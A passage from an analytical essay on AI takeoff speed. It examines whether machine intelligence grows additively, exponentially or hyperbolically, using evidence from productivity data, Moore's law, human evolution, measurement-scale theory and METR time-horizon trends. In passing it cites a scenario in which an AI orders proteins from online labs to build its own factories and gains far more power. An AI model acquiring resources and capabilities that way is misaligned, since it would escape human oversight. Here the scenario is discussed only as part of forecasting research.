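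When Jones and colleagues compared only the central forecasts, the additive model's mean squared error was still less than half that of the exponential model, so its advantage did not come only from describing random fluctuations better. It also did better in most other countries, although the evidence for China was ambiguous. In a version of the paper published by the National Bureau of Economic Research, Jones and colleagues state the main finding more narrowly. They describe US productivity growth as "conditionally additive" and the international data as consistent with this.

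This also helps explain why exponential growth became the default. Jones and colleagues estimate that it takes about ten years to tell the two curves apart when growth is 2% a year and the data have 1% noise. Solow's data ended in 1949 and included a jump in the pace of growth around 1930, which made the curves even harder to distinguish. When Jones and colleagues ran their test on the years Solow had used, it hardly favoured either model. Solow's choice was reasonable at the time, but the evidence available to him did not establish that growth was exponential.

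In Philippon's model, constant additions to TFP raise output per hour by larger and larger amounts, because better technology also leads people to invest in more capital. The percentage growth of output per hour still falls towards zero. In the equation dA/dt = kA^p, this corresponds to p = 0 for TFP and p of about 0.3 for output per hour.

The finding weakens economic growth as a precedent for proportional growth in AI, but it doesn't show that AI will improve additively. TFP is an average over the whole economy, and most industries have no feedback loop like the one in AI research. Philippon finds it hard to think of cases of exponential growth outside computer manufacturing, and says that in services it seems all but impossible "short of a true AI revolution".

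The number of researchers has also grown over the same decades, so a constant yearly gain means that each researcher has been adding less. The AI researcher François Chollet made a similar point in a 2017 essay, arguing that science advances roughly linearly even though the resources devoted to it keep growing. Yudkowsky largely agrees, and suspects that in many fields exponentially growing investment yields about the same amount of progress each year. But he mainly blames bureaucracy and the difficulty of getting more out of a field by adding people, problems that a single AI running on more hardware might not have. The record of slow progress is equally consistent with later discoveries being harder, which would slow AI researchers too.

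### The very long run

Philippon's straight lines hold only within historical eras. Using British data for the earlier centuries and American data for the later ones, he finds that productivity growth picked up around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Each era began with faster percentage growth than the one before, at 0.35% a year after the first break, 0.8% after the second and 3.3% after the third. Over several centuries, a series of lines like this looks like a curve that rises faster than an exponential.

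The economist Michael Kremer found in 1993 that for most of history, the world's population grew faster in percentage terms as it got larger. *Hyperbolic takeoff*, an essay on the forecasting site Metaculus, cites David Roodman's fit of this kind of growth curve to historical world output, which corresponds to p of about 1.5. The essay also shows why p is unlikely to be above 2. If the world economy was growing by 0.1% a year around 1 CE, a curve with p = 2 would have reached infinity around the year 1000. With p = 1.5, the same formula gives a date of about 2001, so the world has already fallen behind that smooth curve too, although Roodman's model allows for random variation.

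Hanson reads the same history as a series of exponential eras, each with a shorter doubling time than the last. Straight lines with occasional breaks, successive exponentials and a single hyperbola all fit it fairly well, so we can't determine the right default from the record alone. But Christiano reasonably points out that someone who had expected growth to stop accelerating at 0.03% a year, or later at 0.3%, would have been wrong both times, so there is no obvious reason to treat today's rate as final.

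Kremer attributed the acceleration to a feedback loop in which more people produce more ideas, and better technology can feed more people. The loop weakened when richer societies stopped turning extra output into more children. AI could restore it. Metaculus' essay notes that making more humans is slow and expensive, whereas an AI could expand by acquiring more processors. The long-run record is therefore evidence for hyperbolic growth where greater output supports more researchers, not for technology in general.

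Philippon's hybrid model shows how growth can be additive for generations and still be proportional on average over many centuries. In the model, productivity normally rises by the same amount every year, but each year there is a 0.5% to 1% chance of a breakthrough on the scale of electricity. The breakthrough resets the yearly gain to some percentage of productivity at that time. If this percentage averages 1.5%, roughly the mean of the three historical values, expected productivity eventually grows exponentially, at about 0.6% to 0.8% a year.

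### Turing and the average person

Chalmers supports his proportionality thesis, the claim that design ability keeps pace with intelligence, by comparing Alan Turing with an average human. In a passage quoted by Thorstad, Chalmers says that even the relatively small difference in their design capacities seems to make a large difference to what they design, with Turing designing a computer and the average human designing nothing of importance.

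Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. Sceptics can accept that returns were high then, but they doubt that returns will stay high through many generations of self-improving machines.

Thorstad also objects that the example confuses intelligence with design ability. In his view, plenty of people alive at the time surpassed Turing in intelligence, yet were far worse at designing intelligent machines. Chalmers could restate the thesis purely in terms of design ability, so that better designers build better designers. But it isn't obvious that the machines Turing designed could design anything, or that the difference between Turing and an average person was small. If we judge Turing's ability by what he designed, the difference was enormous. This way of judging ability would also make the thesis true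 by definition, because ability would be defined by its results.

The comparison also gives no measure of proportional growth, because there is no ratio between designing a computer and designing nothing. The example would fit equally well if people below some threshold of ability could not design a computer. That threshold might help to determine when a takeoff begins, but it would not determine the size of the later steps. The proportionality thesis may still be true, but the example gives almost no reason to believe it.

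### Human evolution

Yudkowsky's evidence comes from the few million years in which natural selection turned apes into humans. By his figures, evolution took about 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans with a brain not much larger than a chimpanzee's, to *Homo erectus*, and another 1.8 million years to get to *Homo sapiens*. He argues that if each improvement in intelligence had been much harder than the last, the second step should have taken far longer than the first. Instead, brain size seems to have grown at a steady or somewhat increasing rate, until human brains were about four times as large as chimpanzees'.

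He also argues from the human brain's energy use, which is about 20% of the body's total. If a mutation allowed the same thinking with 19%, and additional thinking were of little use, natural selection would keep the saving and brains would shrink. Brains grew instead, so better-designed brains must have made additional brain tissue more worthwhile.

Natural selection acts on a species from outside, whereas a self-improving AI would supply its own pressure for improvement, and that pressure would increase as the AI became more intelligent. Yudkowsky concludes that if steady pressure produced steady progress, an AI should improve explosively once it is good enough to start improving itself.

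In this argument, steady pressure produces steady progress, which is additive growth rather than a constant *percentage* gain per unit of effort. Growth becomes exponential when the effort grows in proportion to intelligence, as in Bostrom's case of constant recalcitrance. Yudkowsky doesn't rely on the slight acceleration in brain size, though it might suggest something stronger. He thinks selection for intelligence probably intensified as human ancestors did more with their brains, which could explain the acceleration.

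The main weakness is that nobody has measured either the selection pressure on intelligence or the intelligence it produced. Years are a poor measure of selection pressure. If selection became much more intense, the last 1.8 million years could contain far more of it than the 3.2 million before them, and returns could have been falling all along. Brain size is also a poor measure of intelligence, and Yudkowsky himself thinks most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees lies in how their brains work. He acknowledges that the whole curve is hard to quantify.

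He answers the problem of rising selection with population genetics. A mutation that raises reproductive success by a fraction s has about a 2s chance of spreading through a population of size N, and takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to spread. For a 3% advantage in a population of 500,000, this means a 6% chance and 875 generations. If the benefit of each new mutation had become very small, evolution would have nearly stopped.

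That does limit how far the returns can have fallen, but those returns are measured in reproductive success. If everyone wants to mate with whoever seems smartest, a tiny gain in intelligence can bring a large gain in offspring, as Yudkowsky concedes. The evidence also stops at the human level. He argues that engineers should find each step easier than evolution did, because they can plan ahead and evolution can't. But even if he is right, later steps could be much harder for engineers than earlier ones. Yudkowsky accepts this possibility, though he would be astonished if it happened.

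### Additive, proportional or hyperbolic?

These precedents are hard to compare directly because some describe progress per year and others describe progress per unit of effort. The table makes them comparable by showing how long a thousandfold gain takes if capability starts at 1 and initially grows by 10% a year, first with a constant amount of research and then with research that increases in proportion to AI capability.

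| What a unit of research adds | Constant research | Research proportional to capability |
|---|---|---|
| The same amount each time | 9,990 years (linear) | 69 years (exponential) |
| An amount proportional to A^0.8, as in the estimate for Moore's law | 149 years (slower than exponential) | 12.5 years (hyperbolic) |
| The same percentage each time | 69 years (exponential) | just under 10 years (hyperbolic) |

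Only two of the six cases produce exponential growth over calendar time. Once AI does the research, only constant additions produce it, the pattern Yudkowsky's account of evolution suggests. A constant yearly percentage is therefore a poor default for that period.

The precedents differ on whether a unit of research produces proportional growth. Productivity in the economy as a whole points to additive growth or worse. Moore's law is close to proportional growth, and it is probably the better guide to AI because chip-making, like AI development, has a loop in which better computers help design the next ones, though it is a single case. Yudkowsky warns against choosing whichever historical curve looks most like the expected outcome, and thinks there is no "single grand law" behind all of them. He thinks we should ask what produced each curve and whether the same causes will operate in AI.

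In the table, using 0.8 instead of 1 only lengthens the time from ten years to 12.5. The difference between 0 and 0.8 matters much more. But the 0.8 comes from counting transistors, and a chip with twice as many transistors is not obviously twice as intelligent.

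## Is there a scale on which intelligence can grow by a percentage?

We can count the transistors on a chip, so it makes sense to say that their number grew by 40%. It is much less clear what it would mean for intelligence to grow by 40%, because no generally accepted measure of intelligence has the kind of scale that percentages need. Changing the measure can also turn exponential growth into linear growth without changing what the machines can do, so the claim that intelligence grows by a constant percentage depends on the measure. This doesn't ruin the case for a fast takeoff, because some of its other claims are true on almost any measure if they are true at all.

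### Three types of scale

In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales of measurement by which changes to the numbers lose no information. Three of his types matter here, and different versions of the argument for an intelligence explosion require different types.

An ordinal scale only ranks things. Finishing places in a race, for example, show who beat whom but not by how much, so relabelling 1, 2, 3 as 1, 10, 500 would lose no information. Good's argument needs only an ordinal scale, because he claims only that each machine can design a better one.

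An interval scale also makes differences meaningful, but its zero is arbitrary. Going from 10°C to 20°C looks like a 100% increase, but in Fahrenheit the same change, from 50 to 68, looks like 36%. Chalmers describes superintelligence as being as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. This compares two differences, so it requires at least an interval scale.

A ratio scale has a true zero, so only the unit is arbitrary. Length and money are measured on ratio scales. So is temperature when it is measured from absolute zero, which makes going from 10°C to 20°C a 3.5% increase. A relative growth rate is the change in a quantity divided by its current size, so it is only meaningful if we measure that size from a true zero. Chalmers's proportionality thesis is that 10% more intelligence brings at least 10% more ability to design intelligent systems, so it requires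 a ratio scale.

In Chalmers's 2012 wording, which Yudkowsky quotes, an increase of δ in intelligence yields an increase of δ in the intelligence of the systems that can be designed. If δ is a ratio, the gains compound, and this version too needs a ratio scale. If δ is a difference, each machine only has to add the same amount as the last, so an interval scale is enough.

### IQ and universal intelligence

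IQ, the most familiar measure of intelligence, is a ranking within a population. Test designers convert raw scores so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are, is 15. Someone with an IQ of 130 has done better than about 98% of the reference population. If the designers had chosen an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, the same performance would score 700, which is 40% above average instead of 30%.

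Equal percentage gains in IQ also represent very different changes in rank. A 10% gain from 100 to 110 moves someone from the middle of the population to roughly the top quarter. If scores follow a bell curve, a 10% gain from 150 to 165 moves them from one in 2,300 to one in 136,000. On the same assumption, only about one person in eight billion, roughly the world's population, would score above 195, so the scale ends near there. If we treated IQ as a literal amount of intelligence, a machine a hundred times as intelligent as the average person would have an IQ of 10,000, but no human rank corresponds to that score.

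The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure that doesn't depend on human populations. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment can be a game, a puzzle or anything else in which the agent acts and receives rewards. The score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

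The sum runs over all environments μ that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, which Legg and Hutter cap at 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each additional bit halves the weight, so simple environments count the most. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would score very low, because chess is only one fairly complex environment. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would do better, because it could learn a little in almost every environment.

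Because no reward total exceeds 1 and the weights add up to at most 1, Υ cannot exceed 1. An agent that starts at 0.1 and gains 10% per generation would reach that limit after about 24 generations, so constant relative growth on this scale must soon end. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, illustrates an upper limit with noughts and crosses. Once a player has a perfect strategy, being more intelligent can't help, however fast the player thinks. AIXI, an idealised agent that no real computer can run, has the highest possible Υ, though real agents could get closer and closer to it.

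A limit of 1 does not rule out growth that people would experience as an explosion. Hutter thinks humans are probably far below the limit, which would leave room for a large increase, though he can't exclude the possibility that they are already close to it. Even near the limit, a tiny advantage in Υ might decide which of two agents survives.

Percentages are questionable on this scale even well below its limit. Some environments give high rewards no matter what the agent does, so an agent that acts at random still scores above zero. If it scores 0.2, an improvement from 0.3 to 0.4 is a 33% gain measured from zero but a 100% gain measured from the random agent's score, and it isn't obvious which of these two starting points represents having no intelligence.

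The weights also depend on the programming language used to describe the environments. Legg and Hutter expect the choice among reasonable languages to change the length of the descriptions only slightly, but a difference of just 10 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a thousand. They give simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes their focus on performance in decision making but rejects this reason for the weights. Without agreed weights, we can't even say which of two agents is more intelligent if each is better at different tasks.

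### Learning efficiency, bits and infinite ordinals

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. His measure accounts for what the system knew at the start, how much experience it had and how far it had to generalise. This resembles the psychologist H. Woodrow's definition of intelligence as "the capacity to acquire capacity", and *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) compares it with how we think about children. We are more likely to call a child gifted for learning quickly than for knowing many facts.

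Percentages sometimes make sense on Chollet's approach. If two programs start with the same knowledge, and one needs 500 matches to learn a game to a given standard while the other needs 1,000, the first is twice as efficient. This works because the number of matches has a true zero and the standard is the same for both. If the programs reach different standards after the same number of matches, we need a ratio scale for skill, which was the original problem. Proportional growth on this measure would also reach a limit, because a program that needs 1,000 matches and becomes 10% more efficient with each generation would need about one match after 73 generations.

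If Chollet is right, AI systems might rapidly become more capable without any growth in intelligence, because they might just have had more training. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that accumulating training data does little to help a system meet this kind of definition. It also warns that tests based on the definition might only measure how good a system is at a particular type of puzzle.

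Physical units might avoid these disputes. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) distinguishes the stock of useful structure a system has acquired, measurable in bits, from the efficiency with which it acquires more, measurable in bits per joule. A system that has stopped learning has zero efficiency at that moment, but not zero intelligence. Both quantities have true zeros, so we can calculate percentages for either.

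But a number of bits is already a logarithm. It takes about 20 bits to pick out one possibility from a million, and about 40 bits to pick out one from a trillion. A system that goes from 20 bits to 40 has doubled its score, but it can now distinguish a million times as many possibilities. We can't tell from the bits whether its intelligence has doubled, grown a millionfold, or neither.

Some measures don't allow percentages. *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019) assigns idealised agents levels from the infinite ordinals, which mathematicians use to continue counting after all the finite numbers. An agent's level depends on which ordinals it can recognise from computer codes that describe them. No ordinal is 10% larger than the first infinite one. The paper proves that an agent that knows certain things about another agent must be at a higher level. It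 treats this as evidence against an intelligence explosion, because a designer with that kind of knowledge about its machine could not be less intelligent than the machine. However, the result concerns intelligence only in this sense, and a machine might become much better at science or engineering without moving up this scale.

### Yudkowsky's reasons for a loose definition

Yudkowsky thinks it would be a mistake to begin with a precise definition of intelligence. He imagines early scientists asking why fire is hot. If someone asks what they mean by fire, they should say it is the hot, bright orange stuff coming out of the burning sticks. Defining it as the release of phlogiston, a substance that chemists once wrongly believed burning things gave off, would build a theory into the question. He similarly describes intelligence as the "smartish stuff coming out of brains" that allows people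 to play chess, invent guns and work out gravity from watching the planets.

His own theory is that intelligence is "efficient cross-domain optimization". Optimization means steering the future towards outcomes that rank high in some order of preference, as Deep Blue steered chess games towards positions where it won. "Cross-domain" means the ability works on many kinds of problem. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human engineer can study both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. "Efficient" distinguishes human engineers from natural selection, which also produces many kinds of designs but takes far longer.

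On this theory, a more intelligent system can hit a narrower target among the possible outcomes. This has the same ambiguity as counting bits, since an outcome in the best trillionth can be described as either a million times as hard to hit as one in the best millionth, or twice as hard. Yudkowsky says the definition may not suit discussions of an intelligence explosion, because the narrowness of a target has little direct connection with most of what we can observe in history. He suggests reasoning about growth in more observable quantities instead.

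Yudkowsky also warns against definitions that make an intelligence explosion impossible by definition. Mahoney, for example, defined self-improvement as an increase in the complexity of an isolated program, measured by the length of the shortest program that could produce it. Under this definition, self-improvement provably can't go faster than the logarithm of time. Yudkowsky replies that a machine could invent powerful technology without improving in this sense. The same reply applies to the ordinal measure.

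This is a good reason not to settle the debate by definition. If a machine can take apart planets to build power stations around the sun, it hardly matters whether we call it intelligent. But the loose description works only for claims about what machines will be able to do. "Smartish stuff" has no unit and no zero, so we can't say there is 10% more of it. To put numbers into dA/dt = kA^p, we have to choose a particular quantity for A.

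### Cognitive ability and the power to achieve goals

Magnus Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* distinguishes two things that people call intelligence. One is individual cognitive ability, which includes memory, calculation and reasoning. The other is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, which also depends on bodies, tools, materials, energy and other people. For example, a person with an excellent brain but no arms or legs would not escape a lion.

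*Response to a Conversation on "Intelligence"* (2017) applies the distinction to IQ. Vinding accepts that IQ is very informative, but says it leaves out some cognitive abilities, and that we need more than cognitive abilities to achieve our goals. He compares measures of intelligence with a country's gross domestic product (GDP), a single, informative number produced by countless different activities. He thinks world GDP is a much better guide than IQ to how well a randomly chosen person can achieve their goals.

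Moving between the two meanings can make proportional growth seem obvious. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. An AI system becomes 10% better at cognitive tasks, so it is 10% more intelligent.
2. Intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in general.
3. Building better AI is one such goal, so the system is 10% better at building AI.

Step 1 is about cognitive ability and step 2 is about the power to achieve goals. If we mean the power to achieve goals throughout, step 3 is nearly true by definition, because building AI is part of what we are measuring. Even then, overall power might rise by 10% while the power to build AI rises by less. If we mean cognitive ability throughout, step 3 is a factual claim that could easily be false, because a system could reason much better and still have to wait for chips, electricity or experimental results.

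The power to achieve goals also has some natural ratio scales, such as economic output or the amount of computing a dollar buys, and both have long records of percentage growth. Cognitive ability has no comparable scale. Extending those growth curves to superhuman intelligence therefore means using percentage growth in the economy or computing to draw a conclusion about minds.

Vinding borrows an example from the software engineer Ramez Naam to show what proportional growth would mean for the power to achieve goals. Intel uses computers to design better chips, which then go into the computers that design the next chips. The company, with all its staff and machines, is far more capable than any one person, and it improves itself, yet its growth rate has fallen as it has got bigger. Vinding concludes that asking whether intelligence can explode is basically asking whether the economy can explode.

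That conclusion assumes that better reasoning doesn't quickly bring the other things needed. Lukas Gloor, one of the people Vinding was answering, thought that tools amplify the advantage of being more intelligent than one's competitors. Yudkowsky's scenario, in which an AI orders proteins from online laboratories and uses them to build its own factories, rests on a similar assumption. They may be right that a large gain in cognitive ability would bring a large gain in power, but showing this takes more than using the same word for both.

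Cognitive ability also may not be a single thing. Vinding gives the example of people who are brilliant at mathematics but bad with other people. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) argues that the problem is worse for AI, which is likely to be superhuman in some areas and subhuman in others, and sometimes makes mistakes that few humans would make even in areas where it is otherwise outstanding. There may be no non-arbitrary way to rank such systems, let alone measure them on a ratio scale.

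### The rescaling problem

Even if we could agree on what intelligence is and rank every AI system by it, we would still have to decide which numbers to assign. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* says this is much less widely recognised than the problem of defining intelligence, and illustrates it with chess.

Chess players have Elo ratings, which predict how often one player will beat another. Every 400 points of lead multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so every 100 points multiplies them by the fourth root of ten, about 1.78. If a program starts level with a fixed opponent and gains 100 points a year, its odds of beating that opponent grow by about 78% a year, ignoring draws.

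| Years | Elo lead | Odds of winning | Win rate | Average games per loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 2 |
| 1 | 100 | 1.78 to 1 | 64% | 2.8 |
| 4 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% | 11 |
| 8 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% | 101 |
| 12 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% | 1,001 |

The rating rises in a straight line. The odds grow exponentially, by 78% a year. The win rate rises quickly at first and then flattens just below 100%. The average number of games per loss grows by 39% in the first year and by larger percentages in later years, approaching 78%. So the same program's improvement can be described as linear growth, exponential growth, diminishing returns or accelerating percentage growth, depending on the column.

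Ord says papers sometimes report that chess programs improve only linearly, in contrast to exponential progress elsewhere, when they could equally have called the improvement exponential. All the columns are correct, and which one matters depends on the purpose. A gambler might care most about the odds, while someone playing a single game would care about the win rate. But there is no special reason to treat any one column as the program's intelligence at chess.

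We have more freedom in how we measure general intelligence than in how we calculate ratings, which have an agreed formula. In the next table, each machine designs the one below it, and three measures rank the machines in the same order. Measure B is 10 + log₂ A, and measure C is 1.2 − 0.2/A.

| | Measure A | Measure B | Measure C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human designers | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| First machine | 2 | 11 | 1.1 |
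| Second machine | 4 | 12 | 1.15 |
| Third machine | 8 | 13 | 1.175 |
| Tenth machine | 1,024 | 20 | 1.1998 |
| First three gains | 100%, 100%, 100% | 10%, 9.1%, 8.3% | 10%, 4.5%, 2.2% |

The same ten machines, with the same abilities, show constant relative growth on measure A and a fixed gain per machine on measure B. On measure C, the gains shrink almost exactly as in Chalmers's example of a failed explosion, and intelligence never rises more than 20% above its starting level.

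Chalmers acknowledges that if his argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, there will almost certainly be a rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it fails. He therefore considers only measures that agree well enough with our intuitive idea of intelligence that a high score means far greater than human intelligence. This excludes measure C if the tenth machine is obviously vastly more intelligent than people. It doesn't help us choose between A and B, because our intuitions about machines beyond human level are far too imprecise.

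The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy raised the same objection to Aaron Roth's 2018 model of self-improving AI. Kosoy thought Roth's equations meant little without a definition of the scale. The same growth can be exponential on one measure of intelligence and linear on another, such as the logarithm of the first.

Roth and Christiano's disagreement about what it means for research to have no diminishing returns also depends on whether they meant the efficiency of software, which we can measure, or intelligence itself, which has no agreed scale. If they meant intelligence, the same research could bring constant absolute gains on one measure and constant percentage gains on another.

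Replacing A with a power of A, such as its square or square root, doesn't cause this trouble. Exponential growth remains exponential, although the percentage changes. If dA/dt = kA^p and B = A^c for some positive c, the growth exponent for B is 1 + (p − 1)/c, which is above, equal to or below 1 exactly when p is. For example, if A grows hyperbolically with p = 2, its square root grows hyperbolically with an exponent of 3. So if we were only unsure which power of A to use, we could say that growth is exponential without a full ratio scale. With intelligence, we are also unsure whether to use a logarithm or a measure with an upper limit.

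Rescaling can create an infinity. Hutter imagines a chess program whose intelligence I rises steadily from 0 and reaches the maximum of 1, perfect play, at time 1. If we measure intelligence as 1/(1 − I) instead, it becomes infinite at that moment. Applying the same formula to the win rate gives the average number of games per loss in the chess table. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, since going from almost perfect to perfect play is only a tiny improvement. Ord calls this kind of infinity a coordinate singularity, a term from physics for one that comes from how we measure something rather than from the thing itself.

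### Chalmers's argument without intelligence

Chalmers restates the argument for people who doubt that general intelligence exists. He replaces it with two more specific abilities, G and H. G is self-amplifying, meaning that an increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with G. H is whatever ability we care about, such as scientific ability, and it has to be correlated with G. In his example, G is programming ability and H is some kind of reasoning.

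The formal version assigns a positive number to each system for G and another for H, and has two premises:

1. Humans can create a system with more G than they have, and G is self-amplifying from then on.
2. For any level of H, there is some level of G that guarantees it.

The gains in G then compound as in the original argument, so G passes every level unless something prevents the systems from using their abilities. Premise 2 implies that H does too.

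This removes the need to define general intelligence and makes explicit which correlations the argument depends on. Chalmers admits that abilities that are correlated in humans may not be in machines. For instance, he thinks an explosion in programming ability is more likely to bring an explosion in scientific ability than in happiness. But G only has to be correlated with the ability to *create* systems that have H, so great designers needn't be happy themselves as long as they can design happy systems and choose to.

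The restated argument still contains a percentage, because premise 1 compares ratios of G. Chalmers requires the values of G to rank systems correctly, and mentions only as an optional further requirement that they reflect how much of the ability each system has. If only the ranking matters, premise 1 is too easy to satisfy. Suppose measure C in the table is the true measure of programming ability, so progress soon slows to almost nothing. We can still make premise 1 true by renumbering the machines 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, as in measure A, but it then means only that each machine is slightly better than the last.

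The restated argument then depends on premise 2, which in this case would be false for any important ability that levels off when programming ability does. So it can succeed only if some ability that matters to us keeps improving without levelling off too soon, and renumbering G doesn't help to show that.

Premise 2 also sets no limit on how much G it takes to raise H. Suppose scientific problems come in levels of difficulty, H is the number of levels a system can solve, and each new level takes ten times as much G as the last. If G grows by 10% per generation, G explodes, but H rises by only one level about every 24 generations. If each generation took a year, few people would call that a fast takeoff in science.

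Hutter largely agrees with Chalmers's analysis, but complains that because Chalmers avoids defining intelligence, we have little idea what extremely intelligent beings would be like. For the question of growth, it matters more that Chalmers gives no way of measuring G. His argument requires us to be able to say how many times more of an ability one system has than another, and that is no easier for programming ability than for intelligence.

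### Which claims survive a change of scale?

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives a different kind of reply, which is that some growth claims don't depend on the choice between a measure and its logarithm. If a quantity passes every finite level before a certain date, so does its logarithm, because the logarithm of an unlimited quantity is also unlimited. The p = 2 curve that starts at 1 with 10% growth shows how this works:

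| Years | A | Logarithm of A (base 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10 | 1 |
| 9.9 | 100 | 2 |
| 9.99 | 1,000 | 3 |
| 10 | infinite | infinite |

The logarithm rises much more slowly, but becomes infinite on the same date. Ord calls two measures *similar* if neither can grow without limit unless the other does too. If growth becomes infinite on one measure, it becomes infinite on every similar measure at the same time. In the table of ten machines, measures A and B are similar. Measure C isn't similar to either, because it can't exceed 1.2.

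By Ord's result, the most dramatic claims, such as Solomonoff's hyperbola or Bostrom's example in which intelligence becomes infinite after 18 months, still hold when intelligence is measured on a logarithmic scale. A claim of exponential growth does not, since the logarithm of an exponential curve is a straight line. A claim of faster than exponential growth may not hold either. In Ord's example of monthly growth that rises from 10% to 20% to 30%, the logarithm rises with the square of time, which is slower than exponential growth.

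The result is strongest for growth that continues to infinity, which hardly anyone expects of a real process. Over any finite range, we can turn one rising curve into any other by relabelling the levels, so the shape of growth that stops short of infinity depends entirely on the measure. Ord acknowledges that the classification relies on following the curves to infinity, but hopes it will still be useful for real processes that stop earlier.

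Even if a measure truly reaches infinity, that might mean little if the measure is narrow. Ord gives the example of the average time a system works before making a mistake, which becomes infinite when the system stops making mistakes, even though the system has only become perfectly reliable at one type of task. The time horizons that the research organisation METR uses to track AI progress have a similar limitation.

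Some of the quantities in takeoff arguments don't have a rescaling problem. Computing speed, computing power per dollar and the number of copies of a system all have true zeros, so Solomonoff and the young Yudkowsky could coherently claim that computers improve by a constant percentage. Ord notes that much recent work on self-improving AI likewise models computational efficiency and leaves intelligence out. He calls the result these models predict a labour explosion, because more efficient software lets the same hardware do more work. The models may understate what would happen, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

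It is hard to get from speed to intelligence. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists an objection from the AI researcher Toby Walsh that a dog would never beat a decent human at chess, however fast it could think. Hutter considers a simulated society in which everyone's thoughts and surroundings speed up by the same factor. The inhabitants would notice only that the world outside seemed slower. If only their thoughts sped up, they would have longer to consider each decision and would probably make better ones, though there may be a limit to how much this helps. Chalmers stipulates that extra speed doesn't count as extra intelligence.

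Ord adds that even unlimited computing power might not produce a system that is good at everything. Recent AI progress has relied heavily on training with tasks whose answers a computer can check, and performance might level off on other tasks. So even if efficiency grows by a constant percentage, or becomes infinite in a model, we can't infer how much more intelligent the systems are.

Time is also measured on a ratio scale, and the definition of a fast takeoff depends mainly on time. Suppose one AI system can do the work of a good human researcher, and eighteen months later another can do in a day what the whole field used to do in a decade. The gap is eighteen months whether we say that intelligence has doubled or grown a thousandfold. People can disagree about which abilities count as far superhuman, but once they have chosen, the dates don't depend on the scale used for intelligence.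 Predicting those dates still requires a model of growth, and its variables must be measurable, such as efficiency, research effort or performance on particular tasks.

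## Do measured AI capabilities grow by constant percentages?

The best-known measure of AI performance has grown exponentially since 2019, at a faster rate in recent years. A second measure, which combines many tests, has risen in a straight line. A third falls by the same small percentage each time developers use ten times as much computing power. These measures largely reflect the same progress, and their curves differ mostly because they use different scales. The growth in the resources behind that progress is easier to measure, because we can count chips and researchers.

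### Time horizons

METR's time horizon is the length of the tasks an AI system can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person rather than the AI. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering and machine learning. The shortest take people a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. A mid-length task, finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, takes about nine minutes. One of the longest, speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30, takes eight hours. Professionals with about five years' experience made more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. AI models then tried the same tasks, and a program scored the results.

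For each model, Kwa and colleagues fitted the equation

probability of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a task takes people, β determines how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability and zero into 50%. The expression in brackets is zero when t equals h, so h, the 50% time horizon, is the task length at which the model should succeed half the time.

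A model with a two-hour horizon can succeed consistently at some two-hour tasks and fail consistently at others, rather than having an even chance at each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

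OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. By 2025, the company's o3 model had reached 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon and found that it had doubled every 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240 days), which means it grew by a factor of about 3.4 a year. Horizons at an 80% success rate were four to six times shorter but doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days. METR also tried linear and hyperbolic curves on the models released up to March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better than either. METR rejected a logistic curve, which starts like an exponential and then levels off, because it saw no sign of a slowdown in the data.

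Between 2019 and early 2025, this measure showed constant relative growth. Kwa and colleagues suspected that the pace had picked up in 2024, because o3 was well above the long-run trend. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated the trend with 228 tasks, including more than twice as many as before that take people eight hours or longer. METR corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026, and Poleg's *The Task Horizon* and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* give doubling times from the corrected results.

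| Estimate | Doubling time since 2019 | Since 2023 | Since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original paper, March 2025 | 207 days | | |
| Original tasks, with newer models | 196 days | 165 days | 109 days |
| Time Horizon 1.1, January 2026 | 196 days | 131 days | 89 days |
| After the March 2026 correction | 188 days | 129 days | |

The doubling time has very probably shortened. Whichever tasks METR used, the doubling time was shorter for newer models than for the whole series. The confidence interval for the 129-day estimate, 104 to 158 days, is entirely below the interval in the original paper. But part of the apparent speed-up comes from the choice of tasks. When METR changed the tasks, the estimate for the period since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, although the models were mostly the same.

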